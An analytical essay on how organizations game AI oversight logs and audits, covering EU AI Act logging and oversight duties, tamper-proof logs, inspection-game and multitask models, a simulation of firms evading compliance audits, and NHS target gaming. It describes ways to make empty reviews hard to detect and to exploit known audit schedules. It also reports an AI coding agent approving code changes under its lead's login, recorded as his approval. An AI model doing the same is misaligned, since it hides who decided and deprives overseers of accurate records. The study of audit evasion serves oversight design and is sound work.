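# How organizations game AI oversight logs when audits reward them

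## What oversight logs record and why audits rely on them

An oversight log is a record that a person or an automated monitor checked what an AI system produced or did. An entry usually holds a time, a name, a decision and a reason. Organizations keep these logs because laws, customers and their own policies call for human review of AI decisions. Auditors have no practical way to watch that review, so they read the log instead. When a good audit result depends on the log, a firm has a reason to make the log look better, and it can do so without improving the review. Public services worked under similar targets, inspections and audits for decades before AI, and how their managers and staff responded is probably the best guide to how firms will treat oversight logs.

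### One refusal and its log entry

Picture a city office that decides claims for housing benefit. The office is invented, but nothing about it is unusual. An AI system reads each claim and recommends an award or a refusal. A woman who lost her job in October files a claim and attaches her last payslip. The system adds up her income, finds it above the limit and recommends refusal. A caseworker sees a short summary with two buttons, clicks "approve", picks a reason from a menu and goes on to the next claim. The office sends the letter, and its log has a new line:

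> 3 November 2026, 14:32:07 | caseworker 0417 | claim 88213 | model version 5.1 | recommended: refuse | decision: approve | reason: income above limit

An auditor can tell from this line that the claim went through the review step before the letter went out, which account approved it, and which version of the model made the recommendation. The auditor can also look up in the staff files whether caseworker 0417 had the training and rank to decide such claims. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool for finding gaps in compliance with the EU AI Act, has a similar list of fields that a log needs: system, time, input, output, operator and any risk flags.

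Suppose the payslip included a one-off redundancy payment, and the system counted it as monthly salary. Anyone who read the payslip carefully would have noticed. The log would hold the same line if the caseworker had skimmed the payslip or never opened it, or if a colleague had been clearing the queue under the same login. The auditor also cannot see what the on-screen summary contained, or whether the caseworker could have said no without missing a daily quota. One commenter on a European Commission forum, in the thread *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, points out that such facts exist only at the moment of decision, so nobody can recover them later if the system doesn't capture them then.

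A log can show which account approved a change without showing who made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines twelve weeks of records at Bashi AI, a London credit-analysis startup where Manji is the technical lead. The firm was preparing for a SOC 2 audit of its internal controls because clients were concerned about confidential documents. As evidence, it offered a rule that someone other than the author must approve each code change. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, 263 changes entered the main version of the code, excluding a bot's routine updates, and every one had such an approval. For 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an AI coding agent using Manji's account, and the platform recorded it as an ordinary approval by Manji. In some cases the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and in others it made the decision itself. Manji kept no record of which were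 which, so nobody can now tell them apart. This is one small team described by its own lead, so the 27% figure is weak evidence about other firms, but the same problem can arise wherever an agent shares a person's login.

Auditors still start from such entries because they arrive after the event, when the entries are what remains. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas, says auditors usually begin by asking for the record of one specific case. Bouzoukas wants firms to practice by choosing a recent case and assembling, within perhaps 72 hours, a file with the input, the output, any human edits, the system version in force, the sources behind the result and the named person responsible. This drill tests a firm's record-keeping and can reveal weaknesses worth fixing, but the benefit office above would pass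 it easily.

### The measures auditors take from a log

One entry says little about a whole office, so auditors count across many. Five measures come up most often.

| Measure | Calculation | What it should stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases reviewed | Outputs with a logged decision, divided by all outputs | No output takes effect unchecked |
| Review time | Time from opening a case to deciding it | The reviewer looked long enough to notice a problem |
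| Override rate | Outputs that reviewers changed or rejected, divided by outputs reviewed | The reviewer judges independently |
| Written reasons | Share of entries with a reason, or a reading of a sample | The reviewer can explain the decision |
| Time to close a flag | Time from an alert to the entry that marks it resolved | Somebody acts on problems |

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) include review time and override rate among their proposed indicators of "fictional human oversight". They use this term for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but cannot in practice judge independently. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also calls for the reasons behind rejections, and warns that a high correction rate does not by itself mean good oversight.

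The override rate looks like the most direct of the five measures, but it does not show the catch rate, meaning the share of errors that reviewers detect. Suppose two offices have reviewers who never overrule a correct recommendation. In one, the system gets 2 claims in 100 wrong and the reviewers catch both. In the other, the system gets 10 in 100 wrong and the reviewers catch 2. Both offices log an override rate of 2%, but the catch rate is 100% in the first and 20% in the second, which sends out eight wrong decisions for every hundred claims. An auditor can't tell the offices apart without knowing how many recommendations were wrong to begin with, and the log does not contain that number. Kasneci and Kasneci likewise note that a run of unchanged approvals may mean a strong model or a ceremonial review. At Bashi AI, reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of merged changes once the approval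 rule was in use, up from 2.7% before. Manji concludes only that reviewers objected in some reviews, and does not infer how closely anyone read.

All five measures describe the activity of reviewing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by its result, a lower likelihood and severity of harm from the system. That result is much harder to measure, which largely explains why auditors measure the activity instead.

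### Three legal duties: to log, to oversee, to submit to audit

Laws on AI review impose three kinds of duties, which people often confuse. *Traccia* (2026), which presents a governance platform, treats storing the approval decision, the reviewer's identity and any comments as implementing the EU AI Act's oversight article. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) compares the Act's articles and concludes the opposite, that keeping a log is a different duty from making oversight possible.

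Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider (the organization that develops the system or markets it under its own name) to keep those logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer (the organization that uses the system). According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, only logs of remote biometric identification must name the people who verified a result, so Article 12 does not require the benefit office to record caseworker 0417. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose new logging system identifies the customer organization using the AI but not the individual overseer.

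Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Providers must also enable those people to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes this focus on providers because design and working context also cause the bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system's operation. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, many firms respond with an organizational chart. IAPP asks them instead to name a reviewer and specify that person's authority to decide, the trigger for stepping in and an escalation route.

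None of these four articles applies yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The earlier dates were August 2026 and August 2027 (Cooley, 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards as one reason for the change. Systems already in use before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

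Article 72 requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale, and the postponement does not name the chapter that contains it. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands, so on a plain reading the article already applies. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not yet apply, so the article covers few, if any, systems before December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

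Older data-protection law already applies to the benefit office. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, with some exceptions, from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The article doesn't cover decisions with real human involvement, so evidence of that involvement is valuable to the office. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, in its guidance on AI and data protection, expects reviewers to have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated, so a firm that reads the guidance closely will want some overrides in its log.

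Fewer laws require firms to submit to audits. Under the amended AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can enter the premises of firms whose systems it supervises, examine their records and ask staff to explain them. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces these powers, along with fines for supplying incorrect or misleading information. In the United States, the new state laws cover developers of the most advanced models, not benefit offices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that the act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's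 SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it requires an annual independent audit, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as a first among state laws.

### Four routes to the same clean log

Gaming means improving the measured result without improving what the measure stands for, or while making it worse. It ranges from legally rearranging work to falsifying data. Four hypothetical benefit offices give an auditor the same figures: every claim reviewed, an average review time of four minutes, 3% overridden, and a reason recorded in every entry.

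The caseworkers in one office open the documents, compare them with the summary and overrule the system when it is wrong. This is substantive review, in which the reviewer examines the case well enough to catch an error and has the power to act on it.

Another office began that way, but after the system had been right several hundred times in a row and the queue had grown, the caseworkers gradually came to check only that the summary was coherent. They still spend four minutes on each case and occasionally change a refusal that looks harsh, and their manager hasn't noticed the difference. This isn't gaming, because nobody set out to improve a figure. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for accountability in AI applications, reports repeated warnings in the literature that review becomes ceremonial sign-off when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads fluently enough. Measuring how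 often this happens requires experiments on reviewers.

A third office games its log deliberately. Its manager learned which figures the auditor would examine, so the software now disables the "approve" button for four minutes and fills in a reason from the system's own explanation. Every entry is accurate and no rule forbids the arrangement, but the caseworkers still don't open the payslip. A fourth office falsifies its log, using a script that approves claims overnight under the caseworkers' logins and records invented review times.

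Decayed review calls for lighter caseloads, the office with the grey button needs a different measure, and the office with the script needs an independent record and penalties. The auditor cannot tell from the figures alone which remedy is needed. Real cases also fall between these types. The 71 agent approvals at Bashi AI came from a workflow that the firm had set up openly for its own convenience, but a firm trying to deceive would have left the same record. False entries can also be accidental. On 1 October, a script at Bashi AI read the wrong status field and logged four changes as having passed their tests when they had not.

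### What tamper-proofing proves

Vendors often use cryptography to address worries about logs. In a hash-chained log, software computes a short fingerprint of each entry and includes it in the next one, so anyone who edits an old entry breaks every fingerprint after it. If an outside party holds a copy of a recent fingerprint, the operator cannot rebuild the chain undetected. This stops a manager from secretly changing "approve" to "reject" after a complaint. It does not detect entries that were false when the software wrote them, so the overnight script's entries would still form a valid chain.

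Missing entries are a further problem, since a chain protects only the entries put into it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. An auditor tests this by comparing the agent's log with two records that the agent does not write: an authorization server's log of the permissions it issued and the mail gateway's log of the emails it delivered. For one email, the agent's log records a confirmation click in the chat window, but the server's log shows no permission for it. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the firm's claim. The agent's signed log alone would have shown the auditor only that the email was confirmed.

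It is even harder to establish whether the reviewer could have stopped the action. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that this depends on whether the person had the authority and a usable window of time to intervene when the decision was made, and that a plain action log records neither, however well the operator seals it. The argument is a logical one, and the experiment meant to test it, in which expert panels read different kinds of record, has no published results yet. A firm could add both items to its log to show that the reviewer was free to refuse. According to Zhao, though, even complete and matching records cannot establish what the reviewer understood.

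## What theory predicts when the record is rewarded

A log cannot show what a reviewer understood, so a firm has some freedom over how much review it does for each entry. Economists, psychologists and sociologists have studied what people do with that kind of freedom when the record is rewarded. Most expect the record to improve faster than the work. They disagree about why, and about whether keeping a log makes reviewers examine cases more or less carefully.

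### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly. Each picked the measure of the money supply that had so far moved most steadily with national income, and guided policy by it. By 1975 the relationship had broken down in many countries, often most severely for the measure the bank had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (repeated in Goodhart, 2006). In a first-person account reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

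Suppose a researcher compares fifty benefit offices that keep logs only for their own use, and finds that the offices with longer review times catch more errors because careful people take longer. Then an auditor starts to require four minutes per claim. Every office can meet the requirement without reviewing carefully, so review time no longer distinguishes careful offices from careless ones. Goodhart adds that the people who set the target want to show that firms are meeting it, so they may go easy on a firm even when they can see it manipulating the figure.

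In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim, about American social programs. He wrote that the more weight a statistic carries in decisions, the more it attracts corruption, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He was predicting that the statistic would become less reliable and that the work it measures would get worse. His example was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, probably including some that the burglar had not committed. These confessions raised the clearance rate and made sentencing less just.

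Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, but one anecdote bears directly on tamper-proof logs. In Chicago, vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. People nevertheless trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right to, because jobs and money had always depended on the votes, while until recently almost nothing had depended on the census. If the comparison is fair, how honestly people keep a record can depend more on what is at stake than on the safeguards around it.

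Neither law has a number in it. They don't say how large a reward does damage, or whether some measures survive being rewarded.

### Documentation and scrutiny as two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The teacher is supposed to drill the basic skills that the test covers and also encourage curiosity and clear writing, which it does not cover. Pay for scores makes the teacher work harder but also shifts the teacher's attention toward the tested skills, so a school may do better with a flat salary.

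A small version of the model fits the benefit office. The cost function here is chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A caseworker divides effort between documentation, d, and scrutiny, t. The auditor sees only d. Each unit of documentation brings the caseworker a reward b, which may be a bonus or just a quiet life when the auditor visits. Each unit of scrutiny brings v, the caseworker's own concern to get the claim right. (Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assume that people do some work willingly without extra pay.) The effort costs the caseworker

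> ½(d² + t² + 2γdt)

The squared terms make each extra unit more tiring than the one before. The number γ, which lies between −1 and 1, represents how one task affects the difficulty of the other. Writing things up makes scrutiny harder if γ is positive, for instance because it uses up time and patience, and easier if γ is negative.

The caseworker adds effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. For documentation that point is b = d + γt, and for scrutiny it is v = t + γd. Putting the one equation into the other gives

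> t = (v − γb) / (1 − γ²)

as long as the caseworker does some of both. The reward for documentation appears in the formula for scrutiny, with γ in front of it. So everything depends on the sign of γ. The table sets v = 1 and shows the effort on each task.

| Reward b | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0 | γ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | d = 0, t = 1 | d = 0, t = 1 | d = 0.67, t = 1.33 |
| 1 | d = 0.67, t = 0.67 | d = 1, t = 1 | d = 2, t = 2 |
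| 2 | d = 2, t = 0 | d = 2, t = 1 | d = 3.33, t = 2.67 |

With γ at 0.5 and no reward, the caseworker documents nothing and puts all the effort into scrutinizing the claim. The formula does not apply at that point because it would give a negative amount of documentation. Nothing changes until the reward, b, reaches 0.5, because a smaller reward does not justify the effort of documenting. As b rises further, scrutiny falls steadily, to 0.67 when b is 1 and to 0 when b is 2. An auditor who reads only the log sees documentation, d, rise from 0 to 2 and reports a success. Inquiries into public-service targets have found a good deal of this output distortion.

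Suppose the log measures documentation exactly, and a unit of documentation is worth D to the public and a unit of scrutiny is worth S. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general result then gives the best reward as b = D − γS. Let D be 1 and S be 3. If γ is 0.5, the best reward is −0.5, which would mean fining caseworkers for keeping notes. Nobody will do that, so the practical choice is to offer no reward. If γ is −0.5, the best reward is 2.5, which is more than the documentation itself is worth because the reward also increases scrutiny. If the measure is noisy and the caseworker dislikes risk, the best reward is closer to zero in both cases.

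Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result concerns a worker for whom all effort is interchangeable, so an hour spent on one task is an hour taken from the other. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract pays no bonus, however accurately the other task can be measured. They use this to explain why homeowners seldom pay a builder extra for finishing on time. The homeowner can easily measure lateness but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a builder with a deadline bonus would neglect them.

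They also propose a remedy that leaves the reward unchanged. An employer can split the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. Software that records the time, login and model version does roughly this for a log, because the caseworker no longer spends effort on those fields. The written reason is harder to separate, since it is supposed to come from the person who did the review.

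### Whether writing reasons helps or hurts

The main theoretical disagreement about oversight logs is over the sign of γ. Most people who want more logging assume, usually without saying so, that γ is negative, while most people who complain about paperwork assume it is positive.

The main argument for a positive sign is that time is limited. A caseworker with sixty claims to decide in a shift has a few minutes for each, and time spent on the form leaves less for checking the payslip. The cost function above, if anything, understates this conflict, because it lets total effort grow, while a caseworker with a daily quota cannot lengthen the day. Writing leaves fewer minutes for examining the claim, though it may sharpen the caseworker's thinking in those that remain.

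Some reasons, however, can't be written honestly without doing the review. A caseworker can write "Income above limit" without opening the payslip, but can't honestly write "Monthly salary of £1,900 on the October payslip, redundancy payment left out" without reading it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. The experiment is useful evidence that outside pressure can increase scrutiny, but it concerns accountability for the decision, and a caseworker whose manager checks only the form may come to feel accountable for the form instead. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to test understanding directly by having people explain their work without AI help. In the model's terms,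 this ties the reward to something much closer to t.

γ probably has no single value and depends largely on how the log entry is designed. Choosing from a menu of stock reasons takes a few clicks and prompts no thought, so γ should be close to zero or slightly positive. Requiring a figure from the source document could make γ negative. That effect would disappear if a language model drafted the reason for the caseworker to accept, because the caseworker could complete the entry without looking at the document. The logged reasons would then be longer and better written but would no longer carry information about the review. Measuring the size of these effects would require experiments on reviewers.

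### When it pays to skip the review

In the multitask model, the caseworker actually does the documentation. A firm can go further and log reviews that never happened, as the office with the overnight script did. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is following the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, includes the case in which the inspected party can manipulate the inspector's data.

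The simplest example is a train passenger deciding whether to buy a ticket. Buying one costs the fare, while riding without one costs the fine only if an inspector checks. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, shows that the expected costs are equal when the chance of a check times the fine equals the fare. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that means checking one passenger in twenty. If inspectors check fewer, a passenger who cares only about money won't buy a ticket.

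For an oversight log the condition needs one more term, because an auditor who checks a case may not notice that the review was empty. A firm that cares only about money skips the review when

> chance of an audit × chance that the audit exposes an empty review × penalty < cost of the review

Suppose a proper review of a claim costs $20 in staff time, an auditor checks 1% of claims, and the penalty for an empty review is $5,000. If the auditor recognizes 20% of the empty reviews they check, the expected penalty for skipping a review is 1% × 20% × $5,000 = $10. Skipping saves $20, so the firm skips. If the auditor recognizes 80%, the expected penalty rises to $40 and the firm does the review. With recognition still at 20%, the auditor could also reach $40 by checking 4% of claims or raising the penalty to $20,000, but it is harder to get a budget for more checks or a court to accept a larger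 penalty.

In the same example, a firm would aim its gaming at the auditor's chance of recognizing an empty review. Lowering that chance from 80% to just under 40% would make skipping the review profitable again for a manager facing the expected penalty of $40. A four-minute delay on the "approve" button and a paragraph of machine-written reasons might well do this at almost no cost. The exposure rate will therefore tend to fall as firms learn what the auditor looks at.

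Real auditors also condemn some genuine reviews, perhaps because an expert caseworker was quick. If an audit condemns 5% of them, the honest firm pays penalties too, and deterrence depends on the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. In the weaker audit above, the expected cost of skipping, beyond the cost of reviewing honestly, drops from $10 to $7.50. Avenhaus finds that once false alarms are possible, consistently honest behavior can stop being an equilibrium. It becomes one again if the inspector always checks and publicly commits to a false-alarm rate it will tolerate.

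This analysis assumes that the firm has no interest in getting claims right. Most firms have some, if only because wrong refusals lead to appeals, and avoiding those appeals lowers the net cost of reviewing. Still, when audits are infrequent and rarely detect violations, the penalty must be very large to change the firm's behavior.

### How many entries an auditor has to read

Auditors usually work from a sample. Let q be the share of reviews that are empty, s the chance that the auditor recognizes an empty one on reading it (the same exposure rate as before), and n the number of entries that the auditor draws at random. Each entry has a chance of q × s of giving the firm away, so the chance of finding at least one empty review is

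> 1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ

If 10% of reviews are empty and the auditor can recognize every one, a sample of 44 entries is enough to find at least one with 99% probability. If the auditor can recognize only one empty review in five, the same sample has just a 59% chance of finding one, and the auditor needs 228 entries to get back to 99%. If empty reviews look exactly like real ones, the auditor won't find any even by reading the whole log.

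One empty review in an audit sample isn't enough to show that an office has a policy of filing them. If only 1% of an office's reviews are empty, an auditor who recognizes every empty review still has a 36% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 44. To distinguish a policy from occasional carelessness, the auditor has to estimate the rate of empty reviews, which takes a larger sample than finding one case.

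The formula assumes that the auditor draws the cases. When the firm picks them, as in the practice drills that Bouzoukas recommends, the result describes only the cases that the firm was willing to show, however large n is.

### Announced checks and secret ones

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) shows that whether checks should be announced in advance depends on how strong they are. If there are few police and fines are low, drivers who don't know which roads are watched will speed everywhere, because the risk on any given road is too small to slow down for. Announcing the locations at least stops speeding there. With enough police or high enough fines, keeping the locations secret slows drivers everywhere, and announcing them would let drivers speed on the unwatched roads.

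Suppose a benefit office handles ten types of claim, and its auditor has the staff to check one type a year. An empty review saves the office $20 over a proper one, but costs it $100 on average if that type of claim is audited. If the auditor keeps the choice secret, each type has a one-in-ten chance of being audited, so the expected cost of an empty review is $10 and the office does no proper reviews. If the auditor announces that it will check housing claims, the office reviews those properly and skips the other nine types. If the average cost rises to $400, the expected cost under secrecy is $40 and the office reviews all ten types properly, while an announcement still gets only one type reviewed. Secrecy therefore produces more proper reviews than an announcement only when the average cost is above $200.

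Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. Students who find learning hard do better when the teacher tells them exactly what the test will cover, since otherwise they may not study at all. This suggests that a weak audit of oversight logs should be narrow and explicit. An auditor too weak to deter careless review in general could announce that it will check whether the reviewer opened the source document. Reviewers would then probably open the document but do little else.

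*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) models police who concentrate on one arbitrarily chosen place or period and announce it beforehand. Such crackdowns can work better than spreading the same officers thinly, and traffic data from the Belgian police supported the theory. An AI auditor could similarly pick one type of claim at random each quarter, announce it, and check those claims heavily.

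Timing raises a further problem when the firm can count the auditor's visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) considers an inspector with fewer inspections than periods to cover. With one visit to make in twelve months, and a penalty equal to what the firm would have gained by misbehaving, the inspector's best plan is to visit in January with a probability of one in 13. If no visit has happened yet, the probability is one in 12 in February and rises to one in three in November, and in December the visit is certain. If the inspector can publicly commit to such a plan, the firm behaves as long as a visit is still to come. After the last visit, the firm has no reason to behave until the following year. A firm that knows the date in advance has no reason to behave in any of the other eleven months. A regulator who wants deterrence to last all year has to keep open the possibility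 of one more visit, which conflicts with the usual practice of agreeing an annual audit plan.

Field studies of unannounced inspections can test these predictions.

### A simulation of repeated AI audits

The game models so far mostly concern a single kind of violation. Rules such as the AI Act's monitoring duty will require firms to report figures repeatedly for years, with some choice over how to calculate them. In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) use a computer simulation with invented firms to study this. They set its parameters to be plausible given published studies of the EU's database of content-moderation decisions, and used no real firm's reports.

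The simulation runs for twelve rounds, standing for six years of half-yearly reports. In each round the system has a true score between 0 and 1 on some measure of fairness. The firm reports a score and says how many people it rests on, either 1,000 or 100. The auditor checks some of the rounds. In a checked round the auditor learns the true score and flags the firm if the report is further from it than chance could easily explain. The permitted gap is

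> 1.96 × √( r(1 − r) / n )

where r is the reported score and n the sample size. Around a score of 0.5 this acceptance band is 0.031 for a sample of 1,000 and 0.098 for a sample of 100. The auditor is being fair, since small samples really are noisier. But it means that a firm that overstates its score by 0.05 fails with the large sample and passes with the small one, and the firm picks the sample.

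In the runs where the firm used the small sample in every round, neither a single audit nor four audits at fixed or scattered times caught it. More audits would not have helped, because each one would have applied the same wide band. With a minimum sample of 500, the first audit caught the firm. Burnat and Davidson say regulators rarely set such a minimum because it would flag firms that honestly have few users, any particular number is open to challenge in court, and current EU rules leave firms a lot of discretion over method.

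The small sample also changes who appears in the report. When the firm cut its sample to 100, harm to the people in the report during unaudited rounds fell by about 90% on Burnat and Davidson's measure. The other 900 people were still subject to the same system but were no longer counted. A firm can do the same with an oversight log by reporting its catch rate on a hundred "representative" cases, which lets it choose the cases the auditor won't consider.

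Requiring a minimum sample size does nothing about the rounds the auditor skips. This is the trade-off between coverage and precision. More frequent audits leave fewer rounds unchecked and larger samples make each audit more accurate, but neither can replace the other. Burnat and Davidson also tried an auditor who checks every later round after seeing a suspicious gap. This halved the unaudited harm from a firm that overstated constantly, compared with four fixed audits. It never caught the firm with the small samples, because their wide band hid the gap.

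The most damaging opponent was a firm that knew the audit schedule. It reported honestly in the rounds the auditor would check and overstated by 0.05 in all the others. The firm escaped detection under all five audit policies, including the suspicious auditor's, because every audit found a perfect report. Going from one audit to four reduced the hidden harm only from 550 to 400 on the paper's scale, and only because the firm had fewer unchecked rounds to cheat in.

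One of the five policies picks its audit rounds at random, but the firm in this simulation knows the draw in advance, so the result does not show that random audits fail. Burnat and Davidson say so and avoid calling it a surprise audit. They did not simulate a private draw, though they expect it would remove the firm's guarantee. A simple calculation supports them. If the auditor secretly picks four rounds out of twelve, a firm that overstates in one round has a one-in-three chance of being audited in that round. If it overstates in three rounds, the chance that at least one of them is audited is about 75%.

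The simulated firms follow fixed scripts and don't look for their best response, so the results illustrate weaknesses but don't estimate how common gaming will be. The simulation also makes auditing easier than it usually is for oversight logs, because an auditor who checks a round can always find the true score. The quality of human review usually has no such score unless someone has planted cases with known answers or decided the claims again.

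### Empty records without a plan to deceive

Everybody in these models is calculating something. Sociologists of organizations have an older explanation for empty records in which nobody needs to be.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), argued that organizations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect a proper organization to have them. A school has certified teachers and an approved curriculum, for example, and a company has a planning department. These bring legitimacy and money whether or not they improve the work. When a procedure interferes with daily work, the organization keeps it on paper but works differently in practice, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Decoupling survives because people inside assume in good faith that their colleagues are doing the job, and because nobody is keen to look closely. It describes the benefit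 office, where caseworkers slowly stopped opening documents and the manager never noticed, better than any of the games do.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, applied the argument to auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). As organizations grew, auditors moved from checking the work to checking the organization's own system of controls. That made audits affordable, but it also meant that organizations had to produce something for auditors to check. Power describes much of the result as ritual, because it reassures outsiders whether or not anyone has learned how good the work is. He also saw a danger beyond decoupling, which is that staff can absorb the auditor's categories so thoroughly that they come to think of the auditable part as the job. A caseworker in such an office who fills in the log after an empty review isn't trying to hide anything, because they believe that completing the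 log is the review.

Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which forbade discrimination but was vague about what counted as compliance. In work published from 1992 onward, Edelman found that employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which showed commitment and left managers a good deal of discretion. Edelman called these measures symbolic compliance, though some of them did real good. Over time, courts began to treat them as evidence of compliance. This feedback should worry AI regulators, because the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems, and that word is vague enough for firms to interpret themselves. If most firms interpret it as keeping approval logs, regulators and judges may well come to read the duty the same way.

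The organizational account and the economic models often predict the same log, so an auditor can't tell from the log which is right. Their predictions differ when conditions change. In the inspection game, gaming depends on financial incentives, so a firm that nobody audits or rewards has no reason to produce false entries. Meyer and Rowan would still expect logs kept for show at that firm, as long as customers and peers regard logging as what responsible firms do. They would also expect many firms to adopt much the same template at about the same time.

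The inspection game and Edelman's account also predict different effects from stricter enforcement. In the inspection game, a high enough penalty makes the firm start reviewing properly. On Edelman's account, a higher penalty attached to a vague duty mainly produces more documentation, more sign-offs and a new committee. The inspection game could also produce that result if the added documentation made empty reviews harder to recognize, so the cleaner test is to raise the rate at which empty reviews are exposed without changing the paperwork requirements. A calculating firm should then review more, but a decoupled firm may not respond at all until somebody shows its managers a wrong decision that their own reviewers approved.

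Firms that game their logs on purpose also differ from decoupled firms in what their managers know, and an auditor can investigate this. Managers who game the log on purpose have to know roughly which reviews are empty, so there will be instructions, messages and people who could report it, which makes whistleblower protection worth having. A decoupled firm has no such instructions, and its managers would sincerely tell an interviewer that a person checks every case.

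## Inquiries into gamed public-service targets

Official investigators with legal powers can seize computers, search email and question clerks one at a time to look for the instructions and messages that deliberate gaming leaves behind. Their inquiries are therefore good evidence on how gaming works and what the people involved knew, but much weaker evidence on how common it is, because an inquiry normally starts where somebody has already complained. Some inspectorates avoid this problem by checking a representative sample of records, which shows how many are wrong but seldom why.

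### Soviet plans and English star ratings

In 2001 the British government began publishing star ratings for health organizations in England. Each National Health Service (NHS) trust (a hospital, ambulance service or local health body) received one overall score a year, which combined about 50 kinds of targets and gave the most weight to a few key ones. Managers of low-scoring trusts faced public shaming and a higher risk of dismissal, while high-scoring trusts could expect less inspection. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this system "targets and terror" and compare it with the Soviet economy, which ran its factories by output targets for about sixty years.

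Soviet planners based next year's target on this year's output. A factory director who could have beaten the plan by 25% would therefore beat it by only about 5%, to avoid a harder target the next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Goddard and colleagues found it in English health-cost targets of the 1990s. Giving everybody the same target removes the ratchet effect but encourages a threshold effect, in which results cluster where they only just meet the target, because units that miss it try harder while those well above it can let their performance slip. English ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and Bevan and Hood find that they aimed to meet that figure but not to exceed it. Some allegedly moved depots from the countryside into towns, which would raise the overall percentage while rural patients waited longer.

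Soviet factories also met their quantity targets by neglecting quality, which is a form of output distortion. In another case of output distortion, a major English hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to the hospital's incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

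Whether a target leads to this sort of thing depends partly on who is in charge. Bevan and Hood describe four types of manager:

- "Saints" report their own failures. St George's hospital in London did so in 2000, when it suspended its own heart and lung transplants after runs of bad results.
- "Honest triers" neither volunteer bad news nor hide it. In the 1990s the Bristol Royal Infirmary made no attempt to conceal very high death rates in its heart surgery on children.
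- "Reactive gamers" share the government's goals but will game a target if they have a reason and a chance. When family doctors had to see patients within 48 hours, many local health bodies would not book any appointment further ahead than that.
- "Rational maniacs" reject the goals and manipulate data to hide what they do. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients and seems to have been able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion.

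Shipman is too extreme to be much of a guide to ordinary offices. The idea that people move between the types is more useful. Bevan and Hood expect honest managers to drift into reactive gaming when they lose stars and see their neighbors gain them by gaming. They call this a Gresham's law, after the rule that bad money drives out good. Their evidence for the drift is thin, since nobody had counted the types before the ratings began.

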